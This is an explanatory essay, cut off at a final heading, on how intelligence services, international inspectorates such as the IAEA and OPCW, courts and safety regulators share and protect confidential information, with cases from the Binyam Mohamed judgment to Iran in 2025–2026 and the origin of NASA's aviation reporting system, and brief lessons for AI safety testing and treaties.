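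The Council of the European Union's *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2021), which accompanied the post-Brexit trade deal, has similar rules on equal protection, agreed purposes and written consent. It also covers requests from a court or parliamentary inquiry for the other side's secrets. The recipient must inform the provider and take its views into account as far as possible. If the law requires the recipient to hand the material over, it must try to prevent further disclosure. The recipient does not promise to refuse such requests, because a government with independent courts could not be sure of keeping that promise.

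Pistillo and Stix propose that government AI institutes in different countries use existing agreements of this kind to tell each other about early signs of dangerous abilities in AI models, and some draft AI treaties borrow the third-party rule. The institutes would get tested procedures without negotiating new ones. But the EU–US agreement covers only information that the American government or the EU has classified. It would not protect a company's unreleased test results until one of the two classified them, and classification would make the results harder for the company's own staff to use.

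When the secret is a piece of equipment, the source may be able to avoid handing it over. Under a 2024 agreement on launching EU satellites from the United States, published by EUR-Lex, the European side keeps exclusive access to its classified equipment the whole time it is on American territory. This is much stronger than a promise about a document, because the Americans never take possession of the equipment.

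### Supervising the partner

The political scientist James Igoe Walsh argues in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* that a powerful state can make sharing safer by supervising its partner's intelligence service. In his account, a recipient may cheat by passing a secret on, deliberately or because a spy works in its offices, and a sender may cheat by inventing, distorting or withholding intelligence. Both kinds of cheating are hard to detect because each side hides its sources and methods from the other.

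Walsh's solution, which he calls hierarchy, lets the dominant state decide what the agreement means, monitor the weaker partner's intelligence service and punish breaches. The weaker partner gives up some independence in return for money, intelligence or military protection. Supervision is expensive and causes resentment, so it makes sense only when both sides gain a lot from sharing, cheating would do serious damage and the dominant state can afford to watch closely. The dominant state should supervise less if it already trusts its partner.

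Walsh compares American relations with West Germany and Britain in the early Cold War. Reinhard Gehlen, who had run the German army's intelligence on the eastern front, rebuilt a spy service after the war under American direction. The service had agents, listening posts and access to refugees that the United States lacked, but American officials worried about former Nazis, Soviet spies and a German government that might turn neutral. The CIA therefore placed its own officers in each of the service's departments, received all the service's reports, paid for much of the work and insisted on knowing who the staff were. The CIA kept these controls until shortly after West Germany joined NATO in 1955.

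Supervision got the two sides to cooperate, but it did not keep their secrets safe. Heinz Felfe, a Soviet agent, joined Gehlen's service in 1951 and rose to run its work against Soviet espionage. West German police did not arrest him until 1961, so he had worked there for several years while CIA officers supervised the service.

Britain faced lighter supervision because its interests were closer to America's. The two countries' signals intelligence agreement of 1946 set common security procedures, code words and training. American staff worked at British sites, which gave them direct access to most of the raw intercepts, and the United States paid the larger share of the costs. The sharing continued after Soviet spies were discovered in Britain in the early 1950s. According to Walsh, American officials had concluded that Moscow had penetrated their own government about as badly.

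Walsh's theory better explains why a strong state would trust a weak one than the reverse. The dominant state can reassure its partner by relying on it for some intelligence, as the United States did with Britain, but the weaker partner gets no comparable power to inspect the dominant state. A government could supervise an AI company's security in much the same way, and the company would have little means of checking what the government did with the company's secrets. Supervision also covers only the partner's intelligence service and gives the dominant state no authority over the partner's judges, as the United States discovered in a British case.

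### A British court publishes American intelligence

Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, was in American custody in Pakistan in 2002 and reached the prison at Guantánamo Bay in 2004. In May 2008 he went to court in London to obtain British documents that might help him in a trial before an American military commission. The High Court left seven paragraphs out of the public version of its judgment that August because they summarised American intelligence reports about his treatment. The Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Binyam Mohamed case* (2010) reproduced the paragraphs, which describe sleep deprivation, threats and shackling during interviews.

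David Miliband, the foreign secretary, fought to keep the paragraphs secret, though he conceded that nothing in them was secret in itself. He argued that the material belonged to the United States and that publishing it without American consent would make allies share less. The High Court ordered publication in October 2009, and all three appeal judges upheld the order on 10 February 2010, according to the summary in the Court of Appeal's *Mohamed, R (on the application)* (2010).

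An American court had by then described some of the same treatment in another prisoner's case. Miliband told Parliament that the government would have won the appeal without that disclosure. The court published the paragraphs even though, by Miliband's account, its judges had called the control principle integral to intelligence sharing.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence called the decision "not helpful, and we deeply regret it". A White House spokesman said that the United States had shared the information in confidence. But Global Issues' *The Seven Paragraphs that Shook US-UK Ties* (2010) quotes another, unnamed White House official who expected no broad review of intelligence relations, because the two countries needed to cooperate more than ever.

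The British government later described more serious consequences (HM Government, 2012). It said that the judgment had led to a review of sharing arrangements, and that the United States had withheld some material and become more cautious where it feared disclosure. Ministers were asking Parliament to change the law at the time, so they had a reason to stress the damage, and they did not say what the Americans had withheld. The Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentary committee that oversees the British agencies, offers some support for the government's account. Its members reported in *Green Paper on Justice and Security* (2011) that American intelligence officials had complained to them directly and forcefully.

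Critics thought ministers were exaggerating. A House of Lords committee saw no credible risk that British judges would order the release of secret intelligence. The government replied that claimants had brought at least nine more cases seeking sensitive information. The Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law (2012) pointed out that the government itself expected allies to keep passing on direct warnings that could save lives. The Americans probably held back some less urgent material and kept the relationship otherwise intact.

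Parliament responded with the Justice and Security Act 2013, which extended closed hearings to ordinary civil cases. In a closed hearing, the judge considers secret evidence without the claimant or the claimant's own lawyers present. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate argues for the claimant, but generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with the claimant after seeing it. The Intelligence and Security Committee had warned that closed hearings alone would not reassure allies, because a judge could still order disclosure. It wanted either a legal presumption against releasing foreign intelligence or a ministerial veto. The Act also barred courts from ordering disclosure of intelligence agencies' information in claims like Mohamed's, where a person seeks evidence of someone else's wrongdoing.

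This made the promise to foreign agencies firmer but left people with a grievance against them worse off. The Bingham Centre feared the change would help cover up serious wrongdoing that might involve British officials. In Mohamed's case, the control principle would have let the government accused of the mistreatment decide whether the public could read about it. An AI company with the same veto over a safety tester's report could suppress a bad result, so a source's control over its secrets should probably not extend to the tester's findings.

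### Evidence that a prosecutor may not show

Criminal trials intensify this conflict because the accused has a right to evidence that might help the defence. Rule 70 of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia addressed this by letting a government give the prosecutor information solely as a lead to new evidence. The prosecutor could not reveal the information or its origin without that government's consent. If the government agreed to its use in court, the judges could not demand more material from the government, but they could exclude the evidence if using it would make the trial unfair. When the American general Wesley Clark testified against Slobodan Milošević in December 2003, the tribunal closed the courtroom to the public and let the US government review the transcript before its release.

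Carnegie and Carson note that the tribunal's experience influenced the design of the International Criminal Court. That court's founding treaty also lets the prosecutor accept confidential material as a lead to new evidence, but requires the prosecutor to give the defence anything that may help to show innocence. These provisions conflicted in the court's first trial, of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader charged with using child soldiers.

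The prosecutor had collected more than 200 documents, mostly from the United Nations, that might have helped Lubanga. The UN had supplied its documents in confidence, partly to protect people working in Congo, and would not let the defence see them. The prosecutor could not show them to the judges either, so the judges could not tell whether the trial would be fair. On 13 June 2008, ten days before the trial was due to begin, the judges halted the case, and later ordered Lubanga's release.

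Lubanga stayed in detention during an appeal. In October the appeal judges upheld the halt but reversed the release order. They also held that the court could not disclose the documents to the defence without the providers' consent. The providers then agreed to let the trial judges read everything, and the judges lifted the halt in November. The trial opened in January 2009 and ended with a conviction in 2012.

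The court kept the prosecutor's promise of confidentiality even though its first trial might have collapsed as a result, so the case was not the failure of confidentiality it appears to be. The court's decision should reassure providers more than any assurance from the prosecutor could. The prosecutor's mistake was to accept so much material on terms that prevented the judges from seeing it. An organisation that may later have to prove its fairness needs to agree at the start on someone independent who can see all the evidence.

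### Why partners suspend sharing and then return

When a recipient can't be sued, a provider's main sanction is to stop sharing. The clearest example comes from the Egmont Group, a network of more than 150 national offices that collect banks' reports of suspicious payments and exchange them across borders. In July 2017 it suspended Nigeria's office, which was part of the country's anti-corruption agency. The group said that Nigeria had repeatedly failed to address concerns about the office's independence and its protection of confidential information, including material from abroad. Nigeria passed a law in 2018 that made the office independent, and the group lifted the suspension that September.

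This worked well because Nigeria knew what it had to change and the other members could check that it had done so. They also acted together, so Nigeria could not easily get the same information elsewhere, and each of them gave up only the information Nigeria had been providing.

Britain had much less leverage over the United States in May 2017, after a bomber killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester. American news organisations published the bomber's name before British police had released it, and then photographs of bomb fragments from the scene. The police stopped giving American agencies information about the investigation, but resumed about a day later, after receiving assurances. Other intelligence sharing continued throughout. Britain did not know who had leaked, so the pause punished whole agencies, including many people who had done nothing wrong. Britain presumably wanted to make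 American leaders look for the leakers and to show that it was serious.

A source can also pause sharing because it objects to how its information is used. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean. Britain had long helped the US Coast Guard find such boats and arrest their crews, but from September the American military was attacking boats and killing the people on board. According to CNN, British officials thought the attacks were illegal and did not want to be complicit in them. The British government declined to discuss intelligence matters, and Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, disputed the report. If CNN was right, Britain stopped sharing without any leak having occurred, to enforce its right under originator control to decide what others do with its information.

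The same sanction can serve aims unrelated to secrecy. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week during a dispute over peace talks with Russia, and resumed after Ukraine accepted a ceasefire proposal. A recipient that relies heavily on one provider can therefore lose access even if it keeps every secret.

Partners usually resume sharing because a suspension also hurts the side that imposes it. Walsh's theory helps explain this. Countries that share for a long time specialise, as the United States and Britain did when they divided the world into regions for signals intelligence, and neither can quickly replace what the other collects. After WikiLeaks published American military and diplomatic documents in 2010, Webb asked in *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, a review in the CIA's journal, whether partners would share less.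 Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, argued that governments dealt with the United States because doing so served their interests, whether or not they thought it could keep secrets.

But a threat to stop sharing is weak if the partner is certain to return. In the earlier example, a patient recipient with a one-half chance of being caught expected to lose 50 by cheating, because providers left for good. If providers return after a year, a recipient that is caught loses only 9 from the missed year and 10 from the penalty, so the expected loss from cheating falls to 9.5. A one-day pause would add almost nothing to the expected loss.

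A more credible punishment is to keep sharing but withhold whatever the recipient seems least able to protect. The provider loses little by doing this, so it can continue for years, and it matches what the British government reported after the Mohamed judgment. But it is a poor warning, because the recipient may never learn what is being withheld.

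## International inspectors and the secrets they see

A country under international inspection has less freedom than an intelligence service, which can choose what to share and stop whenever it likes. Once the country has joined the treaty, it must let foreign inspectors into its factories and laboratories. Some inspectors may come from countries it regards as enemies, and they may also be following up tips from those countries' spies. An inspection agency therefore receives secrets from both the state it inspects and the state that supplies the intelligence, and each worries about what the other will learn.

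### What the nuclear inspectors promise

The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't turn their nuclear material into bombs. Article VII of its Statute forbids the Director General and staff to take instructions from outside the agency or to disclose confidential information they learn in their work. Most inspected countries have also signed a safeguards agreement based on INFCIRC/153, a model from the early 1970s. Paragraph 5 of the model obliges the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not pass on what it learns to any state, organisation or person. The main exception is its Board of Governors, which may receive specific details as far as the agency's work requires.

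The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has 35 member countries, and 13 of the seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). An inspected country's rivals can therefore read about its nuclear programme without anyone breaking a rule.

The model agreement lets a country keep its most sensitive design documents on its own territory, where inspectors must come to read them. The United States extends this option to private companies. A firm can ask the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, not to send a document to the IAEA, and the regulator weighs the firm's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate.

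IAEA employees may disclose a secret only to the Director General and to colleagues whom the Director General has authorised, according to one provision in a collection of safeguards texts (IAEA, 2026). This duty continues after they leave. But the agency has no police or prisons, so the most it can do by itself is dismiss an offender, or lift the person's immunity and hope that a national court will act. Many inspectors later return to work for their own governments, which may be the ones the inspected country fears.

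A country can therefore refuse individual inspectors, either when the agency proposes them or at any time afterwards. The agency must then propose someone else, and the Director General can take the matter to the board if repeated refusals obstruct inspections. Iran has used this right heavily. In a June 2025 note, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran said that it had removed inspectors from three European countries in response to those countries' political action on the board. It called the right a sovereign prerogative and said that 125 inspectors were still working in the agency's Iran office. The agency complained that Iran had removed experienced people in a way that weakened inspections. Iran may have been within its rights and still have weakened inspections, because the right that protects a country from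 spies also lets it remove the inspectors who know its programme best.

### How the agency uses intelligence

Inspectors will miss undeclared weapons work if they check only what a country declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the older inspection system had repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. To find such facilities, inspectors rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies as well as their own limited information. Article VIII of the IAEA Statute has always asked members to share information they think would be useful.

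The IAEA can compare a tip with the country's declarations, samples from its buildings, commercial satellite pictures, trade records and information from other members. This sometimes exposes a bad tip quickly. In early 2003 the United States gave the agency documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency's experts established within weeks that they were forgeries. One letter carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade earlier.

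Good intelligence can take years to check. From 2005 the agency received more than a thousand pages about suspected Iranian weapons research, which the United States had obtained. By November 2011 it had gathered information from more than ten member states, along with its own interviews and procurement records, and it judged the material credible overall. But some providers had exercised originator control and not let the agency give Iran copies, so Iran had to answer accusations without being able to study the evidence. The agency complained that the restriction made discussions with Iran harder.

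When the agency set out plans in 2013 to base its inspections on everything it knew about a country, Russia and other members objected that unfriendly governments could feed it false intelligence. Members asked for explanations, and the Director General responded with the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The objection has some force, but without intelligence the inspectors would be as poorly placed to detect secret nuclear work as they were in Iraq.

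### Satellite pictures of North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency came into force in April 1992. North Korea told the agency that it had extracted less than 100 grams of plutonium, all of it in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory at Yongbyon and analysed the dust. Plutonium decays at a known rate, so they could estimate roughly when North Korea had extracted it. The samples suggested three separate occasions between 1989 and 1991, which meant North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had declared.

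Nuclear waste at Yongbyon might have settled the question. American satellite images showed two sites where North Korea seemed to store it. Workers had covered one of them with earth and planted trees on it. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the Director General, requested a special inspection, which allows the agency to visit places a country has not declared. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. At a closed meeting later that month, agency staff showed the board the American images. The board gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accused the agency of serving the United States.

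The agency had used the intelligence well. It already suspected North Korea because of its own samples, so its case did not depend on American honesty, and the images showed it where to look next. The United States lost little by sharing them, because everyone knew it had satellites. Yet the images gave North Korea a reason to call the inspectors partisan. North Korea would most likely have refused a visit anyway, since it might have exposed what the country was hiding. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, but the agency never got to sample the waste, and in 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear bomb.

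According to an IAEA booklet, the cases of Iraq and North Korea convinced the agency to look for undeclared activities. This led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors visit more places but also gives countries more ways to protect what inspectors see there.

### Chemical inspectors and managed access

Chemical inspectors have a harder secrecy problem than nuclear ones, because many of the factories they visit belong to private companies that make pesticides, plastics or medicines. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects them under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. The convention's negotiators worked with the chemical industry and put the secrecy rules in the treaty itself, in its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. The annex has four parts, on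 handling information, on staff, on protecting sensitive sites during inspections, and on breaches.

The first part tells the organisation to request only what it needs. Where possible, staff must store information in a form that doesn't directly identify the factory it came from, and plans or photographs that only an inspector needs can stay locked up at the site. The OPCW classifies information as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected, depending on how much damage its disclosure would do to a country or company. Every employee signs a secrecy agreement that runs for five years after they leave. The OPCW tells a member state at least 30 days in advance which employees will get access to confidential information about it.

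If a member alleges a breach, the Director General must investigate. The Director General can discipline staff and, in serious cases, lift their immunity so that a court can try them. A separate commission, with members from every region, hears disputes between a member state and the organisation. It has apparently never had to settle one. That may reflect good security, but members may also be reluctant to reveal that a secret was lost. The annex also says that the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company that loses a valuable process cannot expect compensation from the organisation.

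Managed access means inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. Under the Convention, a member that suspects another can demand a short-notice visit, called a challenge inspection. The host country may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may let inspectors pick a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them, or admit only one inspector to a particular room. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

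Suppose inspectors suspect that chemical weapons are being made in a workshop where the host country repairs secret radar equipment. The host can put a sheet over the radar and let one inspector check that the shape beneath is too small to be a chemical reactor. An instrument can test the air only for nerve agents. These checks give the inspectors the information they need while revealing very little about the radar. Britain tried such methods at its own military sites around 1990 and concluded that they could work. Measuring a nuclear warhead without revealing its design is much harder and needs special devices.

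No country requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so nobody has tested the full procedure against a determined cheat. Some limits on inspections can also hide violations as well as secrets. When the United States joined, the Senate insisted that no sample taken on American territory could go to a foreign laboratory, and Congress let the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security. Other countries are unlikely to accept fewer safeguards for themselves, and if all of them copied the American terms, inspectors would have trouble proving violations.

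The IAEA's Additional Protocol allows managed access too, and one of the best-known examples is Parchin, an Iranian military site where the agency suspected past work on explosives for a bomb. In September 2015 Iranian technicians wiped surfaces there to collect samples while the agency watched through cameras. Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, visited the building and on the same trip assured Iranian lawmakers that the agency had a serious system for protecting confidential information, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Not to Disclose Confidential Information, Amano Says in Iran*. The agreement on how to take the samples was confidential, which angered members of the US Congress, who had to vote on a nuclear deal without reading that agreement. The samples contained two particles of processed uranium, too few to prove anything but enough to show that the procedure was not a sham. Critics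 who could not see its terms could not judge that in advance.

### How American intelligence used the inspectors in Iraq

The most serious proven misuse of an inspection agency happened in Iraq. In 1991 the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM many of its inspectors, the United States flew U-2 spy planes for it, and Israel supplied intelligence and helped interpret the U-2 photographs.

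Iraqi officials kept moving documents and equipment to keep them from the inspectors. From 1996 UNSCOM tried to track these movements by listening to Iraqi radio traffic, and it needed foreign help with equipment and code-breaking to do so. The eavesdropping was arguably part of UNSCOM's job, but Scott Ritter, the American inspector who ran much of the effort, said that the United States took it over in 1998 and gave UNSCOM little of what it collected. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in *The Washington Post* that American intelligence had also hidden listening devices in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. The devices had intercepted Iraqi military communications for about three years without UNSCOM's knowledge.

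American officials confirmed much of this to reporters, though in public they said the United States had been helping the inspectors to uncover Iraqi deception. How the United States used the information is less certain. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. Some of the targets were units that guarded Saddam Hussein, which the inspectors had studied because those units also hid weapons material. Several analysts concluded that information from the inspections had helped commanders choose the targets. That is plausible, but American commanders had other sources and nobody has published proof.

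UNSCOM never returned. Iraq had obstructed it for years before the newspaper reports, so the spying did not cause the breakdown, but it weakened the position of the governments that wanted the inspections to resume. Iraqi officials' longstanding claim that the inspectors were spies had proved partly true.

A year later the Security Council set up a new body, UNMOVIC, to try to close the gaps. Its inspectors were UN employees instead of people on loan from governments. Blix, who led it, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but would not give them information in return. The inspectors seem to have followed this one-way rule when inspections resumed in late 2002. The rule also allowed them to disagree with their sources. Blix said later that they had visited many sites that intelligence agencies had suggested, found something at only three, and found no weapons of mass destruction at any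 of them.

The rule makes it harder for an agency to improve its next tip, because the agency never hears what the inspectors found. The rule also depends on inspectors knowing what their own equipment does, because a ban on sharing would not have stopped devices that UNSCOM's leaders didn't know about.

### Spies outside the OPCW and leaks from within

On 13 April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers stopped four Russians in a hotel car park next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The men had equipment for breaking into wireless networks in the boot of their rental car. The Dutch government expelled them and said in October that they worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The OPCW was then examining the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in England and a suspected chemical attack in Douma by Russia's ally Syria,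 both of which were awkward for Russia. Russia called the men's visit routine.

The Dutch stopped this operation before it succeeded, so it counts as an attempted theft rather than a breach by the OPCW. Russia was an OPCW member with a legal right to much of the organisation's information, but it apparently still wanted the rest. The OPCW also needed help from its host country's intelligence service to protect itself, which Russia could cite as evidence of bias.

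The Douma investigation led to a breach of confidentiality. In March 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical there, probably chlorine. That May a group of British academics published an internal assessment by an OPCW engineer, Ian Henderson, who thought someone had more likely placed the gas cylinders by hand than dropped them from the air. WikiLeaks later published emails in which another inspector complained that managers had distorted the team's findings. If the dissenters were right, opponents of the Syrian government might have staged the attack.

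An internal inquiry reported in February 2020 that two former inspectors had broken their confidentiality obligations. Fernando Arias, the Director General, said they were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence didn't support their views. According to the inquiry, one had played only a minor part in the investigation, and the other had left before most of the analysis. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people.

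The organisation's secrecy made the dispute worse, although the later and fuller work supports it, because outsiders saw a dissenting document without the evidence that might have answered it. When an agency keeps disagreements secret, its critics can leak them, so an inspector who thinks a report is wrong needs a way to tell member states without going to WikiLeaks, such as a recorded minority opinion.

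### The biological weapons protocol

Governments never created an inspectorate for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it. The outside world learned of this from defectors, as Wasil and colleagues note. From 1995 to 2001 diplomats negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected cheating. Drafts included confidentiality rules under which the new organisation would remove secrets from its reports before circulating them.

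On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, saying it would not reliably catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits by inspectors. Without the United States, which had the world's largest biotechnology industry, the other governments gave up on the protocol.

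Companies that work with microbes had more reason to worry about inspectors seeing their secrets than the chemical industry would have had. Chemical inspectors can program an instrument to look for a list of banned compounds and ignore the rest. In biology, a single swab may pick up a microbe that a company has spent years developing, and a rival who gets it can grow more. Much of the equipment for making a vaccine can also make a weapon, so inspectors would have to study ordinary production closely to tell which one a plant was making.

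Company secrets were only one reason for the rejection. Weeks later, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had been secretly researching germ defence, including building a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Visits could have exposed such work. Many arms control experts also agreed with Mahley that the protocol would catch few cheats. It is hard to know whether stronger confidentiality rules would have saved it, since a government that dislikes an agreement for several reasons will naturally mention the one its companies support.

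### Iran and the IAEA

In the spring of 2025 Iran and the IAEA each accused the other of mishandling secrets. On 14 May inspectors at Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, kept some pages describing parts of its interior and took them to Vienna. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency noticed the mistake, returned the pages on 26 May and expressed regret. Iran called this a breach of the safeguards agreement and later withdrew its acceptance of two inspectors. The agency replied that the pages did not compromise the plant's security and that there had been no breach of confidentiality.

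The agency's answer is only partly convincing. The inspectors should have left the papers at the plant, and a country that insists on keeping documents on site cares where they go as well as who reads them. But the agency reported its own error, and there is no sign that an outsider saw the pages. American aircraft bombed Fordow less than six weeks after the inspection, which probably made the explanation harder for Tehran to accept.

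The IAEA told members on 31 May that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Rafael Grossi, the Director General since 2019, said this dated back a few years, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) adds that the documents included questions inspectors planned to ask. Iran could have used those questions to prepare its answers. In the June note, Iran called the claim slander and said the agency had offered no proof. The agency has not published its evidence, so outsiders have to rely on its word.

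#### The charge that the agency leaked to Israel

On 10 June an Iranian news agency quoted an intelligence source who said that the IAEA had passed Tehran's confidential letters to Israel, according to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*. The source also said that the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. Iran said that the proof was in an archive Iranian spies had taken from Israel.

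Two days later Iranian outlets published a first batch of documents. They included a record that Grossi had requested an urgent meeting with Israel's envoy in May 2016, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025). But Grossi was then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and did not work for the IAEA, and ambassadors routinely meet each other. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) found no concrete evidence in the documents, and Ynetnews' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* described them as mainly the Israeli envoy's personal correspondence. Both newspapers are Israeli and not neutral, but Iran had good reason to publish its strongest documents first.

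Israel could also have learned from other sources what Iran says the agency told it. The UN Security Council named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the best-known of the murdered scientists, in a 2007 sanctions list, and Israeli agents stole much of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. The Jerusalem Post (2025) reports that Grossi called the accusations "lies" in November 2025 and pointed out that the bombed sites were publicly known. Iran's intelligence minister has since alleged that Israel spied on Grossi and his family, according to Channel8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*. If so, Israel may have stolen information from the agency, which would be a security failure rather than a betrayal.

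In four official letters to the agency in June 2025, included in a second *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran accused Grossi of inaction and complicity because the agency did not condemn the attacks. Iran did not accuse him of leaking in any of the letters. On the public evidence, the allegation of a leak to Israel remains unproven and fairly weak.

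#### Why intelligence from Israel cost the agency Iran's trust

Israel has undoubtedly given information to the IAEA. The Jerusalem Post notes that the archive raid gave the agency a significant part of what it knows about Iran's programme. In its June note, Iran objected that the agency was relying on photographs and documents from a country that was attacking Iran and killing its scientists, and that had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran also said that the agency had made several accusations without first showing it the supporting documents.

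A country in Iran's position can't tell how far such a relationship goes. To check an Israeli document, inspectors may need to ask Israel where it came from, and their questions could reveal what they have seen in Iran. The agency's questions to Iran reveal some of what Israel has found, so Israel also has reason to be cautious. Inspectors may therefore pass information between two enemies without saying anything improper.

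If the agency had refused the material, it would have ignored evidence that helped it find uranium traces at undeclared sites. As in North Korea, the samples gave the agency its own evidence, but Iran said saboteurs had put the uranium there. Independent evidence therefore persuades other members more easily than it persuades the accused state.

#### Suspension and the position in late 2026

The board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. Iran accused Grossi of giving Israel an excuse, but Grossi said the agency's warnings "could never be conceived as a justification" for war (Stickings, 2025). The agency only reports to its board and the Security Council, and has no say in whether one member attacks another. That separation gives a country little protection if its enemies read the reports and act on their own.

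On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, citing security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes (Xinhua, *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances*, 2026). An adviser to the speaker of parliament said Iran had barred Grossi from the country for giving scientists' names to Israel (Shafaq News, *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel*, 2025). In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on steps towards new inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement after the agency's board passed another resolution in November (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025).

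More American and Israeli strikes followed in February 2026. The United States and Iran reached an interim deal in June but disagreed about whether inspectors could return before a final agreement, according to PBS's *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating*. By November, inspectors had still not entered the bombed sites. Grossi told the board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

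The most important missing fact is the location of Iran's highly enriched uranium, which the agency last estimated at about 441 kilograms. Iran is legally required to declare it, but an accurate declaration would also be a list of targets, and the agency would report on it to a board that includes the United States. Baker, writing before these attacks, was encouraged that nearly all states had agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and expected that governments might do the same with data centres under a treaty on AI. Such disclosure is much harder to ask for when another party may bomb the site.

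On 6 November, Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reported that Iran's nuclear chief had repeated the charge against Grossi. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) gives a more substantial reason for Iran's concern about confidentiality. The United States had offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran complained about the offer in a letter to the agency. An inspector who sold such information would risk dismissal and perhaps a trial, but $20 million is many times what the agency would pay an inspector over a career.

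## Domestic bodies that collect company and safety secrets

Iran worries that what inspectors learn will reach its enemies. Pilots, banks and chemical companies that give secrets to an agency of their own government often worry more about the agency itself, which may be able to fine them or suspend their licences for what they reveal. They also have reason to care how long the agency keeps the information, because hackers could steal it for as long as it is stored.

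### Why pilots would not confess to their regulator

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, a NASA paper, the United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

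The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in the spring of 1975 and promised not to punish most people who reported their own mistakes. Pilots had already seen the FAA make a similar promise and then withdraw it. In 1968 the agency had offered immunity to pilots who reported near collisions. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that reports fell sharply when the agency withdrew the immunity after about a year, and that participants believed it had manipulated or left out their data. According to the FAA's own chronology, quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), the immunity instead lasted until the end of 1971, when the agency had enough data.

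The main pilots' union asked for a third party to process the reports and protect the people who filed them, according to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008). The FAA turned to NASA, which also does aviation research. NASA had no power to punish anyone, and its scientists wanted the data for their work on human error. Before recommending the new system to their members, aviation organisations got the FAA to agree that the database would not identify airlines or the make and model of aircraft. NASA began taking reports on 15 April 1976.

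Reports increased about tenfold under NASA, as Eisenbraun notes. The change of recipient from the FAA to NASA, and the support of the unions, which NASA's involvement helped to win, probably mattered more than the immunity that many people credited at the time. The FAA's 1975 programme had offered immunity too.

### How NASA handles a report

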